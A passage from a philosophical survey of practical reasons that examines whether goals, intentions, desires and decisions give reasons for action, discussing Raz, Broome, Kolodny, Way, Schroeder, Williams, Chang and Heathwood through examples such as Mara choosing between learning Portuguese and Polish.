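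Rippon replies that a reason to get out of a bad state is not a reason to get out of it in whatever way one likes. Someone can have a reason to go to London but no reason to crawl there on her hands and knees. Which way out a person has reason to take depends on their other reasons. In Rippon's example, a man has good reason to look after his teeth, realises that this means going to the dentist, takes fright and stops intending to look after them. He is now coherent, but he still has his reason to intend to look after his teeth, and he can act on that reason and remain coherent only by going to the dentist. The serial quitter makes the same mistake by dropping ends that he has good reason to keep. This criticism does not apply to Mara if she drops her revenge because she can't bring herself to alter the list.

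On this reply, the difference between taking the means and dropping the end comes entirely from the reasons for the end, as someone on Dancy's side would hope. However, Rippon also wants to leave open the possibility that coherence provides the only reasons there are, in which case there would be nothing to say against the quitter.

The reply also does not cover someone who keeps switching between equally good ends. Mara might drop Portuguese for Polish when she sees the price of the grammar book, then drop Polish for Portuguese when she hears that Polish has seven cases. Each time, she has just as much reason to learn the new language as the old one. Raz thinks that changing course is not inherently wrong, but that a tendency to do it every other day shows indecisiveness and makes a person less effective. This seems right, but it is a criticism of the tendency, and each switch may be faultless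 on its own.

Raz gives a further explanation in a second paper, *Instrumental Rationality* (2005), where he answers several critics. People usually consider some of the trouble a goal will involve before they settle on it. They have therefore judged that the goal is worth the trouble, and unless something new turns up, they have no cause to abandon it when the trouble arrives. If someone adopts a goal without thinking about the means at all, Raz thinks she may as well give up the goal as take the means.

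### Where reasons for means come from

Coherence does not give Mara a reason to buy the grammar book, since she could also be coherent by giving up Portuguese. Raz thinks that having the goal does not give her one either, and that reasons to take the means to a goal come from whatever makes the goal worthwhile. A sick person has a reason to take the medicine because the illness threatens her health and interferes with her life, not because she has made it her goal to get better. Raz thinks people also see their own goals this way, and that they would be megalomaniac or stubborn if they insisted on the means just because their will must prevail.

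According to what Raz calls the facilitative principle, someone who has an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help her do it, but not more than one. A reason is undefeated if no stronger reason outweighs or cancels it. The principle applies whatever the person wants or intends. His example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and has not made feeding her two-year-old one of her ends. She has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to deny that she has a reason to buy the food.

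The principle gives people reasons to pursue many things they will never take up. Annabel has a reason to get a Conrad novel even if she will spend her free time reading Hardy. Similarly, Mara has a reason to buy a Portuguese grammar and a reason to buy a Polish one. Raz considers someone who has decided to see one of two equally good films. If he buys a ticket for that film, he has a better reason to see it than the other. But if he buys a ticket for the other film, he has a reason to change his mind. So if Mara decides on Portuguese on Sunday, then picks up the Polish grammar by mistake and can't return it, she has a better reason to learn Polish because she has already spent the money, despite her decision.

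Raz denies that ends give reasons, but admits that his grounds are not conclusive. He mainly tries to explain away what makes people think they do. His more direct argument is that someone's intention is a fact like any other. The fact that a tree leans northward is no reason for him to go north, and he asks why his intending to go north should be one. The intention makes him more likely to go, but it does not follow that he has any reason to go. Mark Schroeder, one of the critics Raz is answering, holds that ends do give reasons for the means to them.

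Philosophers also disagree about how far the reasons for an end support the means to it. Kiesewetter, in *Instrumental Normativity* (2015), defends the principle that if you ought to do something, you also ought to take any necessary means to it. Way reports an apparent counterexample from Broome. You ought to see the doctor, and you can do so only by taking the day off work. But if you took the day off, you would watch television instead of going. So it seems you ought not to take the day off, although it is a necessary means to something you ought to do.

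Kiesewetter traces such objections to actualism, the view that what you ought to do now depends on what you would in fact do next. On this view, you ought to see the doctor and you ought not to take the day off, but you cannot do both. Kiesewetter later explains, in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles* (2018), that he is concerned with the "ought" people use to state the conclusion of their deliberation, which he thinks does not allow for dilemmas. Someone deliberating about her day needs an answer she can act on, and she cannot act on "see the doctor and go to work".

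White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that Kiesewetter's argument depends on two principles that hold only with qualifications. White calls them Joint Satisfiability (roughly, that a person can meet all their obligations together) and Reason Transmission (that reasons for an end are also reasons for the means). Neither argument depends on whether the person has adopted the end. White and Kiesewetter disagree about how far the reasons for seeing the doctor support taking the day off, and those reasons are the same whether or not you have decided to go.

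An intention can still affect what someone has reason to do if actualists are right about predictions. Raz suggests in a footnote that nobody has a reason to take a step towards something she will certainly not do. On this view, if Mara would never open the grammar book, she has no reason to buy it as a step towards speaking to her brother's in-laws. Her decision on Sunday may make her more likely to open it. But if she were going to study only because her brother would nag her every evening, the book would be just as useful, and she would have the same reason to buy it without having decided anything.

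### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

If Mara keeps her plan and ignores the list, she violates a requirement of rationality. Broome points out that whether she has any reason to comply with that requirement is a further question. The same question arises for many kinds of requirement. For example, convention requires people to shake hands with the right hand. Someone who offers the left acts incorrectly by that convention, but we can still ask whether there is any reason to follow it.

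Raz argues that requirements of rationality do not give reasons of this kind. Suppose the wide requirement gave Mara a reason to avoid intending the snub without taking the means. She could avoid this by striking her colleague's name, and Raz thinks that people have reason to do whatever would bring them into line with their reasons. The requirement would therefore give her a reason to strike the name that she would not otherwise have. Raz thinks that her revenge gives her no such reason, so he rejects the initial assumption.

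Broome accepts that her revenge gives her no reason to strike the name, but he rejects the argument. In his example, someone has a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and she could do so by eating the lunch in front of her or by killing herself. She has a reason to eat the lunch, but Broome thinks she obviously has no reason, however slight, to kill herself. So a reason to bring about one of two things need not be a reason for each of them.

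Raz answers that there may be such a reason, but that other reasons would outweigh it so heavily that mentioning it would normally be misleading. He asks us to imagine someone whose only reason to stay alive is to water a flower that will die within two days. He doubts that it is still clear, in her case, that she has no reason to kill herself to avoid hunger.

Rippon's counterexample is harder to answer in this way, because it does not depend on comparing a weak reason with a strong one. Suppose everyone has a reason to speak the language of whatever country they are in. This is a reason to avoid being in France without speaking French. An Englishman at home could conform to this reason by speaking French, so by Raz's reasoning he has a reason to speak French in England. But he already conforms to it by being in England, and speaking French there would not make him conform any better.

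Rippon also suggests why Raz's inference seems natural. The instructions on a ready meal might recommend microwaving it for four minutes or baking it for thirty. Each method is then recommended, although nobody has a reason to use both. In English, "a reason to do this or that" usually means that either will do. But a reason against combining two things need not mean that either way of avoiding the combination will do. If Rippon is right, the wide requirement might give Mara a reason against keeping her plan while failing to act on it, but no reason to strike the name.

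Raz's argument therefore seems to fail, although there could be other grounds for his conclusion. Broome used to write as if people always had reason to be rational, but he says he "was simply being careless" and is now agnostic.

Kolodny's "Why Be Rational?" (2005) raises other doubts. Way describes two answers that Kolodny considers and rejects. The first is that coherence helps people achieve what they ought to achieve. This may be true in the long run, but on Thursday it would only help Mara hurt her colleague, and a reason to have a disposition is not always a reason to exercise it. The second is that coherence is part of what it is to have intentions. If that meant that nobody could intend an end without intending the means, obtuse people could not exist. If it meant only that people with intentions tend to be coherent, it would not follow that they have a reason to be coherent every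 time. In a later paper, Kolodny also rejects the idea that coherence is worth having for its own sake. He finds it "outlandish" to put this "psychic tidiness" next to pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

Way thinks a better answer appeals to the fact that a goal requires certain means. Suppose you intend to ride a rollercoaster and know that you have to stand in line for it. If someone asks why you should either stand in line or give up the ride, the natural reply is that you can't ride without standing in line. That fact is the reason, and it counts against keeping the intention to ride while not standing in line. If you are wrong about the line, you have only an apparent reason, meaning something that would be a reason if it were true. Way thinks rationality consists in responding to apparent reasons, which explains how Mara can be rational to study Portuguese when her brother's in-laws,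 unknown to her, speak only Spanish.

If Mara cannot give up her intention to snub her colleague, she can avoid the bad combination only by intending to strike his name. It may then seem that she has a strong reason to intend this. Way replies that reasons for one intention do not always pass to another intention that it depends on. For example, Harry has good reason to give money to charity, but he is psychologically unable to intend to give it unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues. Telling them would only annoy them, and giving the money does not require it, so his reason to give is not a reason to tell them. On Way's view, the reason against Mara's combination likewise gives her no reason to intend to strike the name.

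Raz himself explains the obtuse person's failure without appealing to reasons for coherence. He thinks her capacity to respond to reasons is not working properly, which is a fault in her as an agent even if the outcome is better for it. The value of a capacity does not make every use of it valuable. It is good to be able to swim, but there is no reason to swim whenever one can. If a father needs milk for his baby, his reason to go to the shop is that it has milk. It would be strange for him to go to avoid being irrational. Raz concludes that someone who has made murder his goal has no reason to take the means, "not even to avoid the irrationality of not taking them".

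Raz also denies that people are irrational whenever they have an end and do not yet intend the means. He imagines that, after several failed attempts, he has the goal of giving up smoking and believes that only stopping all at once will work, but is still nerving himself up to do it. He has not yet formed the intention to stop all at once, and the delay may be sensible. This is a good objection to Broome's formula as it stands. It would be much less persuasive about Mara on Wednesday night, when she has little time left to nerve herself up.

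Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, reports that most philosophers now see Raz's doubts about means and ends as part of a wider problem about coherence. Sylvan disagrees and thinks that much of what passes for reasoning about means is something else. Suppose I decide to respect your privacy, so I knock before coming into your room. Knocking is itself a way of respecting your privacy, rather than a means to some further result, and I do it for the sake of what I value. Here Sylvan's account fits with Raz's, since it explains why my intention to knock is rational by looking to what I value rather than to a rule about means.

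### Indirect effects

Having a goal can also change a person's reasons for action through another factor. To test whether having the goal itself carries any weight, we can imagine the goal without the other factor, and then the factor without the goal.

If Mara has forgotten by March why she chose Portuguese, her choice is evidence that something favoured it, but only that original consideration counts as a reason to learn it. A diary entry recording that she had found good reasons would be equally good evidence, and nobody thinks a diary entry is itself a reason to learn Portuguese. If she then remembers the song on the bus and realises that it tipped her decision, the decision is no longer evidence that Portuguese had more in its favour, even though she did make it. On the Monday after deciding, she still remembers everything, so the decision gives her no new evidence.

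Reluctance can be evidence too. Raz, following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, notes that someone may fail to pursue an end because she half-consciously realises that she should not. Mara may have left the guest list untouched for this reason. Her reluctance would then be evidence against the goal, even though she still has it.

Decisions can also give people something to lose by reconsidering. In Shemmer's example, a teacher has picked Mill's argument for a class. Another argument would have done as well, and on the evening before the class she considers choosing again. She would lose time that she needs for preparation and would probably end up with nothing better. The lost time and the worse class are her reasons to stay with Mill. If her head of department had assigned Mill, she would lose just as much by changing, although she had never chosen him. And if she were on a long train journey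 with nothing else to do, she would lose nothing by reconsidering, however firmly she had decided. A fee already paid and a late start work in the same way. As Raz notes, someone who turns to a second pursuit after spending time on the first may never become as good at it.

Raz does think that a decision reached after deliberation can give a reason not to reopen the question, beyond the disadvantages of doing so on a particular evening. But he says that such reasons depend on background considerations, which also limit when they apply. He compares this to driving a car, which puts a person under duties because of the general responsibilities everyone has to others. The fact that she is driving matters only because of those responsibilities.

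Other people may rely on what someone has decided. Suppose Mara tells a friend that she is taking Portuguese, and the friend pays for the same course to keep her company. Mara now has a reason not to switch to Polish, because her friend would be left alone in a class she did not especially want. That reason comes from the friend's loss and Mara's part in causing it. If Mara had been lying about her decision, her friend would have relied on her in the same way, and Mara would have at least as strong a reason to turn up. If she had decided but told nobody, nobody would have relied on her. Raz notes that people can even feel trapped with a goal they would be better off without, because pursuing it has put them under obligations to others.

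Raz's view of well-being makes the attitude harder to set aside. He holds that how well a person's life goes depends partly on her success in worthwhile goals. If Mara makes learning Portuguese a goal, doing well at it may improve her life in a way it would not if she had never cared about it. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* describes similar cases. For someone trying to run a marathon every day in August, the one on the twentieth is crucial, while for Raz it would only be a chance to find out what running a marathon is like. Buying a collectable stamp may have no point for anyone who does not collect stamps.

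Raz explains these differences by saying that goals activate conditional reasons that people already have. Everyone has a reason to buy good stamps if they collect them, and collecting them meets the condition. A goal activates such a reason only if it is the person's own and is worth pursuing. Mara's revenge is not worth pursuing, so succeeding at it does nothing for her well-being and gives her no reason to strike the name. Raz therefore does not think that the attitude gives the reason its force, even though the reason would not apply without it.

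A critic could call this arbitrary. Stamp collecting is just as worthwhile for people who do not collect, yet they have no reason to buy the stamp, so the value of the pursuit is not enough by itself either. Raz can reply that the value of collecting explains why anyone should bother with stamps, while the fact that someone collects explains why she has a reason to buy this one. But he has to concede that two people in otherwise identical circumstances can have different reasons because they have different goals. Someone who thinks that we have all our reasons before we adopt a goal cannot accept this, unless she counts the conditional reasons as the ones that matter.

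It is less clear what this means for Mara on Monday morning. Raz is discussing goals that people are already pursuing and have no thought of giving up, which he distinguishes from mere intentions. Collecting is already part of a stamp collector's life, and the next stamp can matter to him because of the others he has. Mara has only decided, one evening, to learn Portuguese, and she doesn't know any yet.

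## The view that desires are a source of reasons

Raz says that a collector has a reason to buy a good stamp because collecting is worthwhile and he has taken it up. Most people would say more simply that he has a reason because he wants the stamp. Drai (2013), in *The Normative Significance of Desires*, starts from how ordinary this kind of explanation is. When someone takes an umbrella because she doesn't want to get wet, people outside philosophy readily accept that her desire both moves her to take it and justifies her in taking it. Drai offers no direct argument for this view, which she thinks is highly plausible as it stands, but tries to rebut philosophers' arguments against it.

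If those rebuttals work, the ordinary view still stands, but the umbrella example gives little reason to prefer it to a rival. Scanlon could say that the unpleasantness of getting wet is the woman's reason, whether or not she is thinking about what she wants. A supporter of the desire-based view needs either a general argument that reasons depend on desires or an example that is hard to explain without desires. Bernard Williams offers such an argument, and Mark Schroeder offers such an example.

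### Williams on what can move a person

In "Internal and External Reasons", included in *Moral Luck* (1981), Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motivations she already has. These motivations include loyalties and long-term projects as well as cravings. Sound deliberation also corrects mistakes. In an example the philosopher Dealy discusses, Bernie wants a gin and tonic and thinks his glass contains one, but it contains gasoline. Bernie has a reason to take a sip in a "subjective" sense but not in an "objective" one. Williams's claim concerns the objective sense, because Bernie would put the glass down if he knew the facts.

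Williams takes an example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family tell him he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if sound deliberation from what Owen cares about could not lead him to enlist, his family are wrong to say he has a reason to, however much they want him to join.

Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* sets out Williams's main argument. People sometimes act for the reasons they have, and those reasons then help to explain what they did. So a reason must at least be able to explain an action. If a consideration connects with nothing Owen cares about, or could come to care about, it could never explain anything he does.

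Finlay, in *Responding to Normativity*, accepts that reasons depend on desires but thinks the usual arguments from motivation fail. These arguments assume, first, that a person's reasons, or her judgements about them, are closely connected to her being motivated and, second, that being motivated requires a desire. A strong version of the first premise is false, because people sometimes judge that they have a moral reason and feel no inclination to act on it. A weaker version might hold only because most people have a separate desire to act on their best reasons, and then the reasons themselves need not depend on any desire. The second premise is either a causal claim, for which nobody has good empirical evidence, or trivially true because "desire" just means being motivated.

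If it is trivially true that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire to act, that desire could result from seeing the reason, as Dancy thinks it usually does. In Darwall's example, Roberta learns how textile workers in the southern United States are suffering. Recognising their suffering as a reason to help moves her, though she had no earlier desire that would explain this.

Finlay replies that responding to a reason is something we do voluntarily, and that we do something voluntarily only when a desire causes it in the right way. So responding to a reason always involves a desire. On Darwall's account, Roberta's recognition of a reason simply produces a new desire in her, which she doesn't choose to have. Finlay thinks that learning about the workers first makes Roberta, who is sympathetic, want their suffering to stop. Their suffering then strikes her as a reason to help, and she chooses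 to act on it.

This depends on a narrow idea of what counts as responding to a reason. Finlay acknowledges that people usually draw conclusions from evidence automatically, and he has to deny that they are then responding to reasons in his sense. It seems more natural to say that they are responding to reasons without choosing to. If so, Roberta's concern could be a response of the same kind. Finlay also admits that his conclusion falls short of the one he wants, because a reason might exist without a desire even if nobody can respond to it without one.

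Williams's view faces a well-known objection. Suppose someone walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond, feels nothing, and could not come to care through any amount of sound deliberation. Williams's view implies that he has no reason to save the child. In Parfit's version, a smoker does not care about her further future and would remain indifferent however well informed she was, so the view implies that she has no reason now to stop. These are serious objections to the claim that all reasons depend on desires, but someone who thinks that only some do can agree that the passer-by and the smoker have reasons that don't depend on their desires.

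### Ronnie, Bradley and the party

Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, introduces his theory with an example. Ronnie and Bradley have both been invited to a party tonight where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes to dance, and Bradley can't stand it. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Since we know of no other difference between them, their reasons seem to differ because of what they like, or because of some further psychological difference that goes with it.

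Schroeder's theory, which he calls Hypotheticalism, explains all reasons in the same way. For a fact R to be a reason for a person to do A is for R to help explain why doing A would promote something she desires. Doing A promotes something if it makes it more likely than it would be if she did nothing. Ronnie desires to dance, and the dancing at the party helps explain why going would promote that desire, so it gives him a reason to go. It gives Bradley none, because he has no such desire.

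In this account, the desire is what Schroeder calls a background condition, not R itself. He rejects the view that a person's complete reasons are facts about her own psychology. This answers the complaint that people seldom think about their desires when they deliberate. Ronnie is right to think about the dancing, because the dancing is his reason. The account also avoids the double counting that Dancy objects to.

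Schroeder can therefore accept much of Dancy's conclusion, since neither thinks that Ronnie's desire to dance is his reason for going. They disagree about why the dancing counts in favour of going. Dancy would look for something worthwhile about dancing, while Schroeder thinks the explanation is Ronnie's desire.

Schroeder thinks that having a reason simply consists in having the right sort of psychology. There is no further principle behind the desire, which makes the desire a source of the reason. The term "background condition" could suggest that the desire only triggers a reason people already had, as punching someone triggers a reason to make amends. But Schroeder denies that there is a more basic reason to do what satisfies our desires. If there were, a Humean could not coherently explain that reason by a desire.

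In *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy*, Schroeder (2010) concedes to Dancy that his book gives no argument against value-based theories. The book does argue for explaining reasons in non-normative terms. Two situations cannot differ in what people have reason to do unless they also differ in some non-normative way. Schroeder thinks this needs an explanation, and that it would have a good one if facts about reasons just are non-normative facts of some kind. He describes the argument as suggestive, not conclusive, and it leaves open which non-normative facts to choose. Someone could propose, for example, that having a reason to do something just is the fact that doing it would lead to knowledge. Heathwood finds this less plausible than a reduction to desires, because reasons seem to pull us towards acting, as desires do and facts about an act's effects do not. Critics dispute whether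 the pull of a desire is the right kind of pull.

### Schema Detach

In his contribution to the exchange with Raz, Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, defends an inference he calls Schema Detach:

- If someone has an end E, and doing M is a necessary means for her to achieve E, then there is a reason for her to do M.

If the inference is valid, and Mara has the end of learning Portuguese and can learn it only by buying a grammar book, then she must have a reason to buy the book. She must also have a reason to strike her colleague's name from the guest list. Raz and most other philosophers reject the inference because of implications like this second one.

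Schroeder argues that Raz cannot reject this view so easily. Raz's case against reasons to be coherent relied on the principle that a reason to do one of two things is a reason to do each. But Raz also says that people who refuse to take the means to their ends are not functioning properly. If there is any reason to function properly, then by his own principle there is a reason for each way of doing so, and taking the means to one's ends is one way. Raz would have to show that nobody ever has any reason to function properly, which is hard to believe of something he calls an ideal.

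Raz can reply that there need not be a reason to use a valuable capacity, such as the ability to swim, on every occasion. And anyone persuaded by Rippon's example of the Englishman will reject the principle that both Raz and Schroeder rely on. So the argument challenges Raz's combination of views but does not show that Schema Detach is valid.

Schroeder also has a more direct argument. Suppose Mara can become coherent either by buying the grammar book or by dropping Portuguese. Buying the book seems to satisfy the pressure she is under, while dropping Portuguese only escapes it. Similarly, someone who has made a promise can keep it or persuade the other person to release her from it, but only by keeping it does she do what she promised. The wide requirement treats Mara's two options alike, whereas Schema Detach explains the difference by giving her a reason to buy the book.

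This is convincing about Portuguese, but the reasons for learning the language could explain the difference just as well, as Rippon suggests. The argument works only if the same difference appears when an end has nothing in its favour. Mara's revenge is such an end, and it is hard to see giving it up as an evasion.

Schroeder limits his claim to desires, which matters for her decision on Sunday night. He says he does not really know what to think about ends if they are intentions, and that the interesting question is about desires. So someone could agree with him about Ronnie and still think that merely deciding on something gives no reason to pursue it.

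### Radios, mud and grass

Warren Quinn's "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want to hear music or news, or to escape the silence, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn argues that a state like this cannot justify what the man does, although it reliably moves him to do it. Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, compares such states with the workings of a vending machine, which takes in a dollar and releases a can of Coke. Nobody thinks the machine's internal state gives it a reason to release the can. If a desire is only a state that produces behaviour, it is hard to see why it would give a person a reason to act.

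In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says that he wants a saucer of mud, not for any purpose, but just because he wants it. Anscombe thinks we will not understand him until he tells us something that makes the mud seem desirable in some way. Her point is about what it takes to want something. If she is right, it isn't clear that the man has a desire at all, so he isn't a clear example of someone whose desire gives him no reason.

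A Humean might welcome this, because if neither man really desires anything, neither is a counterexample. But she would have to say what they lack. If desiring something requires seeing good in it, she has accepted most of what Scanlon says about desires, and the apparent good will look like the real source of the reason. If it requires less, the radio man may have a desire after all. Finlay, for instance, thinks that to desire something is to direct one's thinking towards it for its own sake, and the radio man could scheme, for no further purpose, to get at the radio in a locked office.

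Another response is to accept that strange desires give reasons. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in places like park squares and well-kept lawns. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. In Rawls's theory, a person's good is what a rational plan of life would contain for him, and Rawls accepts that counting grass is this man's good. With these details, the man is more eccentric than absurd, and stopping him would be unkind.

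But the grass counter enjoys counting, and a value-based philosopher can agree that this gives him a reason to count. Without the pleasure, he is much more like the radio man, and it is no longer obvious that he has any reason to go on. Moreover, Rawls is discussing what is good for people, so using his reply to defend a theory of reasons requires a premise connecting the two.

### Informed and endorsed desires

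Many supporters of the desire-based view count only the desires a person would have in better conditions. Heathwood lists some proposed conditions, such as knowing the relevant facts and vividly imagining each option. Richard Brandt adds a process he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". These restrictions work well for Bernie, who would not want to drink from his glass if he knew what was in it. They may not help with the radio man, since he might know everything about radios and still turn them on.

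A well-known example from Parfit raises the same problem in a more extreme form. A man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose torture next Tuesday over a hangnail on Wednesday. He knows that the torture will hurt, that he will be the one to suffer it, and that Tuesdays are only a convention of the calendar. Since he has made no factual mistake, better information need not change his preference. Yet it is very hard to believe that this preference gives him a reason to choose the torture.

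The view might instead be restricted to desires that the person endorses, since the radio man presumably finds his own disposition baffling. If endorsing a desire means judging that its object is worth having, the view again relies on values. If it means wanting to have the desire, we can imagine a radio man who also wants, for no reason, to keep his disposition. This second desire seems to need support as much as the first.

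Heathwood turns this into a general argument. If someone wants X because it will lead to Y, and Y because it will lead to Z, she must eventually reach something she wants for its own sake. On the desire-based view, she can't say that she wants this last thing because it is good. She has no reason to want it, so her desire is arbitrary, and Heathwood doubts that an arbitrary state can give anyone a reason to act. It wouldn't help if everyone who deliberated perfectly ended up wanting the same things, because they would still have no reason to have those desires rather than different ones or none at all.

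A Humean can answer that explanations have to end somewhere. Some value-based philosophers say that there just is reason to want certain things, and the Humean may find this no more informative than saying that people just want them. But value-based philosophers at least have something to say to a person who wonders whether to keep wanting what she wants.

### A great many weak reasons

Schroeder does not rely on any of these restrictions. Some critics think he should not have let uninformed desires give reasons. He replies that he could easily exclude them, as long as the restriction did not mention anything normative. He left them in partly to show how much his main defence could handle. He accepts that people have reasons to do all sorts of things that they seem to have no reason to do, but says these reasons are extremely weak.

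Schroeder's defence depends on his explanation of why we are inclined to deny such reasons. His example is "you have a reason to eat your car", which sounds plainly false. It sounds a little less mad when he adds that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. It sounds almost acceptable when he adds that this is about as poor as a reason can be, and that it would be irrational even to consider eating the car. Schroeder explains that we usually mention reasons because they deserve some weight in deliberation. If someone says that there is a reason without saying what it is, we assume even more readily that she has a fairly good one in mind. So a true statement that there is a reason will tend to sound false when the reason is very weak.

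This shows that we should be careful about trusting the intuition that there is no reason to do something. But the car example works partly because the reason it offers is of a familiar kind. Iron is good for people, and a value-based philosopher could agree that this counts very slightly in favour of eating the car. Learning that the radio man is disposed to turn radios on does not give us a reason of this kind.

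The defence also works best where strong reasons on the other side make a weak one hard to notice. Suppose the radio man is alone with nothing to do, next to a radio that is off, and turning it on would disturb nobody. If his desire gives him even a tiny reason to turn it on, then he ought to do so, setting aside the slight effort of reaching for the switch. We can't explain our doubts about this by pointing to a much more important reason against it.

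Schroeder suggests that the badness of an end may weaken the reasons it generates. He compares this to how new information can weaken a reason for belief. If you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off, you have a reason to believe that he stole it. Learning that Tom has an identical twin weakens this reason, and learning of a third identical brother weakens it further. If you then notice a film crew and hear the director call for another take, you seem to have no reason left. Schroeder thinks this may be the limit of the same weakening, where a reason of minimal weight remains. The immorality or irrationality of an end could similarly reduce a reason almost to nothing.

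The comparison is helpful, but it makes the weight of a reason depend on something besides the desire. Schroeder accepts this. He denies that a reason's weight matches the strength of the desire behind it, and his book gives a separate account of weight. He needs one because Mara may want her revenge very badly and still have only a very weak reason to pursue it. But if her reason is so weak because her end is worthless, a critic will ask why the worth of an end should determine a reason's weight but have no bearing on whether the reason exists.

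The theory may also fail to account for some reasons. Everyone seems to have a reason not to do what is morally wrong, whatever they want. In his book, Schroeder hoped to show that almost any desire could explain such reasons. He now prefers the more modest claim that every moral agent has at least one desire that could explain them. He also says he had not worried enough about whether his explanation, though better than its rivals, was good enough.

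### Feeling like it

Chang agrees with Quinn about the radio man but thinks another kind of desire does give reasons. Sometimes, when walking along a pavement, she feels like turning a cartwheel. She doesn't think she has a reason to, and nothing compels her, but the idea appeals to her. She calls desires like this "affective" because they involve a felt attraction to something. The radio man's urge, as she understands it, is a motivational push without any attitude towards turning on radios.

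Chang also rejects Scanlon's claim that a desire involves an apparent reason. She describes a diabetic who feels attracted to a piece of chocolate cake, though he knows that he dislikes chocolate and that a single bite would kill him. He can want the cake without any tendency to think he has a reason to eat it. A small child can want mashed carrots before she has the concept of a reason.

To show that such attractions can give reasons, Chang uses the story of Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay. Suppose it just feels like eating the one on the left. Chang thinks it now has most reason to go left. That reason need not be that it will enjoy the left bale more, since we can suppose that it would enjoy both equally. Nor does it need to go left to avoid frustration, since it would not mind ending up with the other bale. And she denies that it goes left for no reason,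 as people do when they drum their fingers without noticing.

Chang says that if the ass felt like going left but went right, we would be puzzled and look for a reason to explain it. We certainly would be puzzled, but we expect animals to follow their inclinations, so we might look for a cause even if the inclination gave the ass no reason to go left. The example would be stronger if we could criticise the ass for going right, and it is hard to see what the criticism would be.

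Chang thinks these reasons can matter even when a person's other reasons are not tied. If she feels like Chinese food, that counts in favour of it even when Italian would be better in every other respect. An attraction to philosophy might give someone more reason overall to pursue it, even if their other reasons favour becoming a doctor. But such feelings are irrelevant to some choices, as in Tanyi's case of the drowning strangers. On this view, if Mara's other reasons for learning Portuguese and Polish are equal and she feels more like learning Portuguese, she has more reason to learn Portuguese. Schroeder is not committed to this answer, because he denies that stronger desires always give weightier reasons.

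The two philosophers also disagree about what the desire contributes. For Chang, the fact that someone feels like doing something is itself a reason, though she argues that what ultimately makes it a reason can still lie outside the person, in features of the action. If she runs from a cockroach she knows is harmless, her action has something in its favour when described as a way of allaying her fear. Schroeder holds almost the reverse, that the desire explains why other facts are reasons but is not usually a reason itself. Dancy's argument about double counting applies more directly to Chang's view, and she replies that felt attractions need not rest on a prior reason that we could count twice.

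Shaw (2020), in *Do Affective Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, explains the significance of these experiences by their function, and doubts the view of Chang and some later philosophers that it comes from how the experiences feel. This approach has to specify the function, which cannot just be to move people to act, because Quinn's radio man is also in a state that does that.

### Enjoyment and welfare

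Value-based philosophers instead explain the case of Ronnie and Bradley by saying that Ronnie would enjoy the party and Bradley would not. Copp and Sobel object that enjoyment itself seems to involve an attitude like desire. Heathwood agrees about enjoyment but still thinks desires give no reasons.

Heathwood considers someone who is in the mood for chocolate and is choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The value-based explanation of her reason to choose chocolate is that she will enjoy it more. Heathwood doubts that enjoyment is a single feeling, because basking in the sun and working on a Sudoku puzzle seem to have no feeling in common. He adds that people can grow tired of a perfume that smells just as it did before. He concludes that to enjoy an experience is to have it while wanting to be having it. He explains liking in the same way, so he would reject the view that liking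 an experience is quite different from desiring it.

It may now seem that the woman's reason to choose chocolate comes from a desire after all. Heathwood gives two replies. The first is that she will have this desire only while she is eating. The main arguments for the desire-based view are about what can move a person now, and a future desire may not move her now, just as it doesn't move Parfit's smoker. David Sobel finds this terminology questionable, since future desires are still desires. Heathwood acknowledges that his own reply does not apply to people who hold the desire-based view on other grounds.

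His second reply is that the desire is only part of what gives the reason, just as truth is only part of knowledge, since nobody can know something that is not true. If knowledge is worth having, we have a reason to find things out, but not a reason to make more sentences true. Similarly, tasting chocolate while wanting to taste it may be good, even though the wanting has no value by itself. This seems right, and it means that a philosopher with a value-based view of reasons can allow that people with different tastes have different reasons.

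Heathwood treats welfare in the same way. He is attracted to the theory that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, but he thinks she benefits only if she still wants the thing when she gets it. Brandt imagines a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to when he turns fifty, the ride will do him no good, and his parents need not plan for it. On this theory, a person benefits from getting a thing while she wants it, and wanting it is not enough by itself. So Rawls's grass counter could be right about his own good even if his present desire is not a source of reasons.

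To choose between Heathwood's explanation and Schroeder's, we need cases in which what someone wants differs from what he would enjoy. Suppose Ronnie longs to dance tonight but would hate it. On Schroeder's unrestricted theory, he still has some reason to go, while on Heathwood's he has none if nothing else is at stake. Heathwood's answer seems better, though a Humean who counts only informed desires could agree with it. Now suppose Bradley dreads the party but would love it. Heathwood can say directly that Bradley has a reason to go. Schroeder can say so too, but only because Bradley, like nearly everyone, wants to enjoy himself.

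Neither case settles whether a desire gives a reason when both options would be equally enjoyable. If Mara would enjoy learning Polish as much as Portuguese but feels slightly more like learning Portuguese this evening, Chang thinks she has slightly more reason to learn Portuguese. On the value-based view that Heathwood is inclined to accept, Mara's preference gives her no extra reason to do so.

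## The view that decisions and commitments create reasons

Mara's decision on Sunday night could matter even if her slight preference for Portuguese doesn't, because she made the decision, whereas she just finds herself with the preference. On the transmission view, the decision adds nothing, and the reasons to buy each grammar book come from the reasons to learn that language. This works well for the Portuguese book. But Polish is as good a choice on Monday as it was on Sunday, so the view seems to imply, oddly, that Mara has as much reason to buy the Polish grammar after choosing Portuguese as she had before.

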